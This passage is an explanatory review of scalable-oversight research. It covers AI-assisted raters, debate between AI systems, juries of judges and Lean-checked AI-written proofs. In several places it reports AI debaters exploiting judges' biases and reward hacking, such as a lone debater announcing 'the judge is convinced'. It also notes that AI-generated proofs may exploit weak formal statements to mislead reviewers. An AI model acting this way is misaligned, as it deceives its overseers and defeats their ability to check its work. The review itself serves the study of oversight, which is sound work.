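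A much simpler strategy can produce the same pattern. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, for a score of 55%. The model is right 65% of the time, on both the questions the person knows and those they don't. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, the pair scores 79% (40% plus 65% of the remaining 60%). This is higher than either scores alone, although the person never caught a mistake on a question they couldn't already answer. On harder questions, where the person knows none of the answers, the pair scores the same as the model.

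Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this in the original transcripts. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. This is consistent with people answering what they knew and deferring otherwise, but it doesn't prove it, because a hard question can cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer. Still, the data give little support to the idea that longer questioning exposed the model's mistakes.

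On QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Wen's team later used, the length of the conversation made no difference. People had five minutes with a story too long to read in that time, so they could rarely know the answer already. The simple strategy therefore can't explain the benefit on QuALITY, and some of what Bowman and colleagues observed may have been real checking.

### Explanations, sources and questions

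The form of the help matters as well as its accuracy. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si et al., 2023) compared people checking factual claims with ChatGPT's explanations and with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. People worked faster with the explanations and did about as well overall, but they followed the explanations too readily when these were wrong. The explanations stated a conclusion that readers of the passages had to reach themselves.

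*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how different parts of an AI's help affect raters. The researchers had built a fact-checking model that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim in a sentence and gives a verdict with a confidence level. The sentences came from answers by Google's Gemini. Because the model's output always had the same parts, the researchers could show raters some and hide others. They compared nine versions of this help with no help, using different raters for each, and focused on 280 sentences for which the model's confidence was low.

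Only one version significantly improved accuracy. It showed the search results and selected quotations but left out the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence. When the model's hidden verdict was right, raters with the quotations were correct 79.3% of the time, against 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, against 61.5%, which is not a reliable difference. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the model was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) had warned that an overall improvement can conceal such harm unless researchers separate the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong.

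By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and the complete output, with its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate. Help that suits beginners may therefore need to be changed or removed as they improve.

Another approach is to phrase the explanation as a question. In a 2023 experiment, Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether short arguments were logically valid. People recognised more of the flawed arguments when the AI asked a question about the reasoning than when it stated what was wrong or gave no help. But the AI was always right, so the result can't show whether questions protect people from bad advice. The guidelines in the study by Recchia and colleagues were also questions, but they came from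 a model that had just made the mistake they were meant to uncover. Danry's participants also had the whole argument in front of them, while someone checking a claim about surgery has to find the evidence.

### Labels and scores that the AI fills in first

Many companies save money by having an AI system label data first and then having people correct the labels. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 participants, who read greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. Each of ten tables came with a suggested figure, and the researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong.

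Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged a wrong one. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than the other participants, because the requirement made agreeing the quickest way to finish. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. The best predictor of accuracy was the participant's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured at least a week earlier. Sceptics caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts. A designer could have one person flag errors and another correct them, so that nobody saves effort by agreeing.

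Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between raters can make such labels look better than they are, because raters who start from the same suggestion may all accept the same error.

A common remedy is to have people judge before they see the AI's answer. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used this order in *EduPanel*. Twelve experts with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw scores and reasons from EduPanel, an AI judge built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They said how far they agreed with each and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors could be checked from the video.

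Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 51% of the errors that made a video look too good and 40% of those that made it look too bad. Larger errors were easier to notice, but the experts still caught only 55% of the four-point errors, in which a 1 replaced a 5 or a 5 replaced a 1.

How useful such objections are depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 scores are wrong. At these rates, experts would object to 44 of the wrong scores and to 90 of the 900 correct ones. About two thirds of their objections would be mistaken, and they would miss the other 56 errors.

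The experts rarely changed their own scores, though, revising 21% after a planted error and 17% after a correct AI score. Recording a score first may have protected them from bad advice, but it may equally have kept them from taking good advice. Some of EduPanel's advice was good, including its correction of a video on cell division in which the narrator placed DNA copying in the wrong phase, an error all 12 experts had missed.

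On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's view. Part of this improvement comes from how the error was measured, since the person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. Measured against the experts' own first scores, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10. The study also had no comparison group that scored the videos twice without seeing the AI's view. Dong and colleagues treat a rise in agreement, from 0.38 to 0.50, as independent evidence that the AI helped, but people who have all read the same advice would agree more even if the advice were bad.

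Judging first doesn't fully protect raters either. The participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues also gave a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer, and still drifted towards its mistakes. Most of them had nothing to base that first judgement on. The experts had watched the video, so their first scores were based on some evidence. An early judgement is most likely to help when the rater has already examined the evidence.

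### Showing more than one answer

If seeing a single answer sways people, a designer can show them the case for several. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people chat with GPT-3.5 about questions of the same kinds. The model alone scored 75%, and people with the chat scored 69%. Others also saw the model argue for each of the two answers, and they scored 73%. That was not reliably different from the model alone, so showing both sides may have reduced the loss in accuracy, but it didn't make people more accurate than the model.

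Tests at Google DeepMind had similar results. In one version, Jain and colleagues gave raters two complete reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The reports did not make raters perform worse when the model's verdict was wrong, but they did not help when it was right. Raters may have ignored the reports, which contained twice as much text as raters saw in any other version. Si and colleagues had also found that explanations for both sides made people less credulous, but did not improve their accuracy more than retrieved passages did.

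Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was least confident. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But most of the gain came from raters adopting the model's correct suggestions. Accuracy rose 17.4 points where the model was right and only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

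Shi and colleagues tried two forms of help on their collection of safety tasks. In the first, Claude Sonnet gave up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without showing how confident it was in each. In the second, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The researchers compared panels of three raters with and without help, and separately analyzed the items the same AI model got right on its own and those it got wrong.

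| Accuracy of the panels | All items | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help (compared with Sonnet) | 62.5% | about 76% | 36.7% |
| Up to three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | about 84% | 20.6% |
| No help (compared with Gemini) | 62.5% | about 78% | 36.2% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | about 89% | 21.8% |

Panels with help corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, as the last column shows, even though the first column suggests that help made little difference. The last column matters most for oversight, because a rater who agrees with the AI when it is right adds nothing to the AI's judgment. Panels with help also did worse on dangerous material. Unaided panels correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans by AI agents, while panels with the two kinds of help correctly judged 81.2% and 84.9%.

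Showing raters a list of Sonnet's alternative answers did little to help them when its first choice was wrong. In the items about lying models, when another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose it only 11% of the time. Splitting the task into smaller questions also left raters less to do than intended. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

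Shi and colleagues did not run this part as a randomised experiment, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the change. The helpers also lacked web search, which the AI models had when they worked alone on two of the factual datasets, so the helpers' suggestions on those datasets were probably worse. Still, both kinds of help reduced corrections by similar amounts.

### Sending people only some of the items

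A designer can also leave the raters unaided and choose which items they see. In the Google DeepMind project, Jain and colleagues sent people only the sentences on which the fact-checking model's confidence was 62% or lower. They measured confidence by running the model 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it gave its most common verdict.

Over all 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of unaided raters was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the raters did better, at 71.3% to the model's 60.5%. The gain from this kind of routing is the share of items sent to people multiplied by their lead over the model on those items. Here that is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points, which brought the combined accuracy to 89.3%.

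When raters also had the model's quotations, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. This comparison overstates how much the quotations helped, because those ratings came from a later round open to people who had taken part before. In the final round, practised raters without any help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones.

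Routing has worked less well elsewhere. In Xu and colleagues' study, it added only 0.4 points. People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on just 8.9% of the items, and the model was about as confident on those as on the items it got right. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and raters. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, routing scored on average 0.3 points lower than using only people or only AI, whichever was better.

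The method depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. In the Google DeepMind data, the model made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were on sentences that went to people. No rater saw the other 125 because the model was confident about those sentences. Also sending raters a random sample of the confident answers would at least show how common such errors are, provided the raters don't see the AI's verdict first.

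## Debate: two AIs argue and a person judges

Showing raters a written case for each of two answers did little to improve their accuracy, but neither case included a rebuttal of the other. In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers to a question and attack each other's arguments, and a person reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight. Developers would train both systems to win, using the judge's verdicts as the reward in place of ordinary ratings.

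*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of someone who wants holiday advice. One AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The first has no answer, so Bali wins. The person only had to see that the reply dealt with the objection, without having to think of either one themselves. They also didn't have to hear every possible argument about the two places, because a skilled debater picks the objection most likely to win, and its failure is evidence that the others would have failed too.

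The hope is that false answers lose, because each has a flaw and the opposing AI gains by showing it to the judge. A person who can follow an argument, or check a fact once someone points to it, could then judge answers they could not have worked out alone.

The same incentive can also work against the truth, because training rewards only winning and debaters will use whatever persuades. If a judge likes having a prejudice confirmed, the debater who confirms it has the advantage. Irving and Askell therefore described debate as an amplifier that would make good judges' verdicts better and bad judges' verdicts worse. They suspected that debate works only when judges are above some threshold of ability, and did not know whether people are above it.

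### What a fair test needs

Irving and Askell listed criteria for experiments that could settle this. The experimenter must know the right answer in order to score the verdicts, but the judge must not know it, and the wrong answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, since otherwise a direct question would be enough. The full argument should be too long for one debater to write out, so that the exchange matters. Honest debaters shouldn't win because human liars give themselves away in ways an AI would not, such as by hesitating. The experiment needs enough questions and people for reliable statistics. Ideally, the questions are realistic and some involve known biases.

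The judge must also be able to check some facts. If two debaters see a coin land, and one reports heads while the other reports tails, no argument can help a judge who didn't see it.

Irving and Askell built a game that shows how few facts a judge may need. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is, while the judge sees only the rectangles they draw. At the end, each debater may reveal one pixel. The honest debater can press the liar about smaller and smaller areas until they disagree about a single pixel, then reveal it. The honest debater usually won in informal play, but a judge could also expose the liar by asking both debaters to name as many details as they could in 15 seconds. This works because people find it hard to invent details that fast, so it might not work on an AI.

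An informal trial with expert debaters went worse. They argued about a question in theoretical computer science and could point the judge to short pieces of a definition on Wikipedia. Even the layperson who was present throughout chose the dishonest expert, because the layperson had misunderstood the question and the honest expert never noticed. In the next trial, judges could ask questions.

A result can also depend on how practised the debaters are. Even if honest beginners beat dishonest ones, a dishonest debater with thousands of rounds of training might still win.

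### Hiding the text from the judge

In the first human experiments, reported in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that neither one nor two turns of debate helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. The questions came from QuALITY, the dataset that the teams led by Wen and Bowman also used.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read the story but hid it from the judge. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge decides whether to accept it.

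| Who argued | Judges' accuracy with debate | Judges' accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| AI systems of 2023 | 78% | 80% |

With human debaters, judges' accuracy came close to the 89% that people score on the hard questions with unlimited time to read the story. With AI debaters, debate had no advantage over a lone adviser. This was partly because the AI systems argued badly for wrong answers, so a lone AI adviser misled fewer judges than a lone human adviser did. Judges also rated AI debaters 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with their opponents' points, compared with 2.5 for human debaters.

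*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, and chose each argument from 16 drafts. Debate now helped both human and AI judges, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Human judges were more accurate than AI judges under every protocol.

Hiding the story meets two of Irving and Askell's criteria, because the debaters know more than the judge and can give the judge verified quotations to check. But it also makes the result harder to interpret, because a quotation that settles the question helps a judge who hasn't read the story, however good or bad the argument around it. These experiments therefore show that opposing debaters will find useful evidence for a judge, much as selected quotations helped Google DeepMind's raters. They show less about whether people can follow reasoning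 beyond their own ability.

Debate helps less when the judge sees the same material as the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's gains over consultancy were smaller in experiments with AI judges in mathematics, coding and logic than in the hidden-story experiments. In their own tests, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

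When the question is about a story, judges also have no prior opinion about the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, which many people already have opinions about. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy for every type of judge. The most accurate judges, at 78.5%, were AI models that the researchers told to judge as a person with a particular background and beliefs.

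### Judges who start out wrong

A larger study measured what happens to people who begin with a mistaken belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as quantum computers and the 3D printing of organs. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic and gave their confidence. In one case, they had to decide whether the United States in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights or had funded research into them and given up.

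Each participant then read a debate about the specific statements or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words, wrote their turns simultaneously, and did not know what the judge believed. Participants could not look anything up.

The five experiments produced 507 human judgements in total, of which 172 came from the two conditions in this table:

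| Condition and general belief at the start | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, mistaken belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, correct belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, mistaken belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only 4 switched the other way, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. After consultancy, 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy still raised people's average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 out of 100 compared with 58 to 68.

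Debate corrected more people than it misled, but accuracy afterward was only 57.6%, which is far from reliable. Random guessing between two options would score about 50%, and with 92 people the margin of error is about ten points either way. People whose general belief was mistaken still did slightly worse than chance after the debate. Part of the rise in accuracy also reflects the low starting point, since random guessing after reading would have raised it to about 50%. But random guessing would have made about 19 of the 38 people who were right at the start switch to the wrong answer, and only 4 did, so the arguments clearly had some effect.

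The comparison with consultancy is less certain than the final scores suggest. The nine-point difference could be chance in groups of this size, and the consultancy group started ten points higher. The evidence for debate comes mainly from which way people changed their minds. Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant defended the wrong statement half the time. An AI system that just answered the question would be right more often. Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, all weaker than the debater. When the researchers gave these models no particular belief, they chose the right statement about 80% of the time before reading any debate. A person who accepted one of those models' answers would have been right more often than the people who judged debates.

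These judges also had few facts to check. In the debate about American policy, one side cited Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976, and the other argued that nobody can ban an aircraft that doesn't exist. A reader who hasn't heard of Concorde can't see which side is wrong, and is in much the same position as the judge of the unseen coin. Unlike the debaters in the experiments with a hidden story, these debaters could not offer verified quotations, which may help to explain why accuracy was so much lower.

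AI judges benefited less consistently. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed models to hold a correct or mistaken general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief, raising its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was correct and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was mistaken. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with either belief. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to revise it for strong reasons, so some of these results may show how a model handles conflicting instructions.

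### Debaters who exploit the judge

Carro's debaters argued for assigned statements without being trained to win. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, estimated how much a debater could gain by exploiting judges' biases. They had AI models write 68 debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of them, one side, sometimes the correct one, used a style of argument aimed at a known bias. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

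The styles moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 14 points. Of the manipulated debates, the study kept only those that had swayed at least one AI judge. The figure therefore describes arguments selected for their effect, though training would also select for effect, and far more thoroughly.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the gap may be partly because the stories where the true side spoke first were easier. Still, it supports Carro and colleagues' precaution of having both debaters write at once. Among judges who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. This may be because more careful readers tend to look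 for physical evidence, but a designer could test whether asking every judge to do so would help.

Dishonest debaters can also win by using ambiguous language or by building long arguments whose flaws are hard to find, as they did in 2020 human studies at OpenAI cited by UK AISI. To counter ambiguity, Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent saved earlier in the debate. This makes it harder for the opponent to change what its words meant. Human debaters can't be copied, so experiments with people can only approximate this method.

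Researchers have begun to train models through debate, with an AI model as the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that this training made answers to mathematical problems more accurate but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. When a single model argued without an opponent, it learned tricks such as impersonation and announcing that "the judge is convinced". Adding an opponent reduced this exploitation, known as reward hacking. An extra turn of rebuttal raised accuracy with a weaker judge almost to the level reached with a stronger judge and no extra turn.

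### A judge who is wrong about a few questions

Most theoretical work on debate assumes that the person's answers are right, or wrong only at random. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) asked what a debate could still establish if people are consistently wrong about some questions and nobody knows which.

In this model, a debate breaks a large claim into small questions and puts some of them to a person (the "human oracle"), who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions. One AI, Alice, argues that the claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may overrule the person's answers on at most a fraction ε of the questions. If both debaters are good enough, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of overruled answers.

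Suppose there are 100 possible questions, all equally likely, and ε is 2%, so Bob can overrule two answers. Alice claims that an undated letter was written before 1950. Her first argument is that the letter describes a visit to a bakery, the bakery stood in Mill Street, and the city demolished Mill Street in 1949. She needs all three answers, so Bob can defeat the argument by overruling one, even if all three are correct.

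In her second argument, any one of three clues would be enough: a 1948 postmark, the signature of a woman who died in 1947, or a reply dated 1949. Bob can overrule two of these answers, but the third still supports Alice, so she wins. If the letter dates from 1960, this argument can succeed only if people are wrong about all three clues, and the model assumes they make at most two errors. The rule therefore protects against false claims even when nobody knows where the errors are. However, some true claims lose because their support is too fragile. With ε at 3%, Bob could overrule all three answers, and Alice would need a fourth clue.

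In practice, Bob could not list in advance every question to overrule. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. Testing the copy on randomly chosen questions would show whether it overrules more than the permitted share.

The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions one counts. Suppose people answer 10,000 everyday questions and get 100 wrong, so ε is 1%. Trained debaters choose their questions differently, and if they learn to steer the argument so that half of their questions come from those 100, people will be wrong about half of what decides the debate. Irving notes that developers can always see which questions trained debaters ask but may not know the natural mix of questions. Whichever set of questions one counts, the limit on people's errors remains an assumption.

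Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get better answers with more resources, for instance from a team of experts with more time, and estimate ε from how often ordinary judges differ from them. That requires knowing which mix of questions to sample. It also fails if the experts make the same error as ordinary judges, as the physicians who ranked symptoms for Tversky and Kahneman did. Irving also suggested raising ε until debate no longer makes useful progress on the task, then lowering it slightly, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It sets ε by whether debate still makes useful progress, not by how often people are wrong.

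Wei Dai also suggested that the rule might give Bob too much power. If the model covers a million questions on every subject, an ε of 1% lets Bob overrule 10,000 answers. If only fifty of those questions bear on the letter, Bob could overrule all fifty, and no true claim about the letter could win. Irving's reply discussed how to set ε but did not address this point. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that the rule uses a single fixed fraction, although people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated.

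### From one judge to a jury

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a jury of diverse judges might reduce this risk. Their argument is theoretical, but Carro and colleagues tested parts of it.

People who had read the same debate were sorted afterwards into groups of three, 72 groups in all. Each group's answer was decided by a vote that gave more weight to more confident members.

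| General belief of the group's majority | Groups | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| Mistaken | 36 | 19.4% | 44.4% |
| All groups | 72 | 45.8% | 65.3% |

An ordinary majority vote reached 62.5%, so weighting votes by confidence produced the right answer in only two more groups. Confidence was still somewhat informative. In the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of individual judges were right, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more, but only 28% of judges were that confident.

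The overall accuracy of 65.3% is better than that of most individual judges, but it depends heavily on who is in the group. Groups in which most members began with the mistaken belief were still wrong more often than right, because voting keeps an error that the majority shares. A developer can't avoid these groups without already knowing the answer.

Discussion did not remove the shared error either. In another experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

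AI judges let the researchers examine group pressure more closely. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were outnumbered after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Across panels of three that did not have to agree, outnumbered judges changed their answer more often when it was correct (26%) than when it was mistaken (18%). People may behave similarly, but this experiment didn't measure that.

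Mixing different AI models and assigned backgrounds reversed the pattern. In mixed panels of seven, 28% of outnumbered judges who were wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who were right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in these panels, while accuracy fell slightly in panels of seven identical models, from 50.9% to 48.1%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that when AI judges make highly correlated errors, a majority vote can do worse than the best single judge, because the extra votes mostly repeat one another. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels. They also varied the models and backgrounds together, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped.

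## AI-written research: machine-checked proofs and safety arguments

In a debate, a person decides which argument holds up. For mathematical proofs, software can now check whether the argument holds up. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs in such detail that a program called the kernel can check every step. People still have to judge whether the theorem means what its author intended. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

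### Millions of lines of proof, about twenty to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines that a person does need to read, which contain the statements of the theorems and the axioms, or basic assumptions, on which the proof relies.

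In words, the main statement is that if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s that is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. A number theorist can check that sentence against a textbook without knowing anything about the proof.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result a day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

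Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were identical to the official copies. This check matters because someone who changed the definition of ζ could prove a statement that looks right but means something else.

Without Lean, people have to check the argument itself. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it (OpenAI, *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*). Careful readers can still miss mistakes. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) translated a paper by three mathematicians into Lean, found many errors and omissions in their proof, and repaired them all.

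### How a formal statement can miss its target

Lean requires every function to return a value for every input, even where ordinary mathematics has none. Its natural numbers start at 0, so subtracting 3 from 2 in them gives 0. Division by zero also gives 0. These conventions are harmless to someone who remembers them, but they can change the meaning of a statement that looks correct.

Suppose a researcher wants to prove that two programs always take the same number of steps, where a(n) and b(n) are the step counts for an input of size n. The researcher writes that a(n) − b(n) = 0 for every n. This would mean that the counts are always equal if they were ordinary integers, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would be negative, so the statement means only that a(n) is never larger than b(n). If the first program always takes 2 steps and the second always takes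 3, Lean will still accept a proof of the statement. The kernel has checked the proof correctly, but the statement is weaker than the claim the researcher intended.

Division can cause the same problem. A requirement that a system's failures divided by its tests stay below 1% holds for a system that nobody has tested, because 0/0 is defined as 0. A rater who knows the conventions can check what happens in these cases at each minus sign and division, which is much easier than following a long proof.

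Mathematicians had to consider whether an arbitrary value in Lean could make the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis false. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean's version must have one. Mathlib's construction includes a term that becomes 1/0 there, and Lean's convention for division by zero gives ζ(1) a value of about −0.977. When David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it did not exclude s = 1, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. A proof in Mathlib shows that the value isn't 0, so the statement means the same with or without the exclusion.

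People usually notice when a formal statement is accidentally false, because attempts to prove it fail and a one-line refutation of a famous hypothesis would look suspicious. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof. Training a model to produce proofs that Lean accepts could favour proofs that exploit such weak statements, much as RLHF favours answers that exploit raters' mistakes.

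A theorem's name can misrepresent what was proved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, call it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. Users can even redefine the natural numbers. On the community's chat forum, Lean Zulip (2025), Kim Morrison therefore suggested that people who publish AI-generated proofs put the claim in its own file, with no special notation, no imports from outside Mathlib, and few or no new definitions. The Lean Language Reference now recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possible attempts to mislead and comparing them with a trusted file of this kind.

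Readers can also test a statement by changing it. Artificial Wasteland removed the conditions from the Riemann statement one at a time and used Lean to prove what followed. Without the exception for negative even numbers, for example, the statement is false, since ζ is zero at −2. This helps because people may recognise a wrong consequence more easily than a wrong definition.

These cases show how statements go wrong and how people notice, but they don't give an error rate. They also concern one of the most closely read statements in mathematics. Three of the five theorems in Alpöge's release concern relatives of ζ called Dirichlet L-functions, and their statements came with the release rather than from Mathlib. Mistakes are probably more likely to survive in new statements on obscure topics, which fewer specialists read.

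### What a checked theorem leaves open

A Lean proof covers one statement, while the accompanying papers may claim much more. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers, along with a Lean proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The Lean theorem establishes that some space has the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere but is not smoothly equivalent to it. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many such spaces. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean theorem does not cover this claim, and that the Lean proof takes a different route from the lead paper. Mathematicians therefore still have to check the lead paper's argument, even though its main conclusion is secure.

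Many other AI-written results have no Lean proof. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue from October, marks the results that have Lean proofs and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

Even when Lean has checked the whole result, people have to decide what it implies. In November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polytope is the number of edges on the shortest path between its two most distant corners. The conjecture held that the diameter is always less than some fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of flat sides, or facets (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). Kalai, who led a public attempt to settle the question in 2010, reports that experts are planning an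 online seminar to study the new work.

Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimisation, accepted the result without reading the proof. She writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the Lean certificate was enough, and spends much more space on what the result means. The simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems, traditionally moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope. If two corners can be extremely far apart, no version of the method that moves this way can always be fast.

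But practical versions of the simplex method slightly change the problem's numbers, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that one such version is fast. By an AI system's estimate, the smallest polytope in the disproof has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. A newspaper that reported "AI proves the simplex method is slow" would therefore draw a bad conclusion from a correct theorem. Lean can't catch that mistake, because the formal statement doesn't include the claim about practical software.

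### Why safety research is fuzzy

Bowkis and colleagues class drawing conclusions from a research paper as a fuzzy task, in contrast to crisp tasks such as proving a mathematical result, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus precisely. The hard ones are those that people also systematically misjudge. For example, physicists in the 19th century widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through a substance called the aether.

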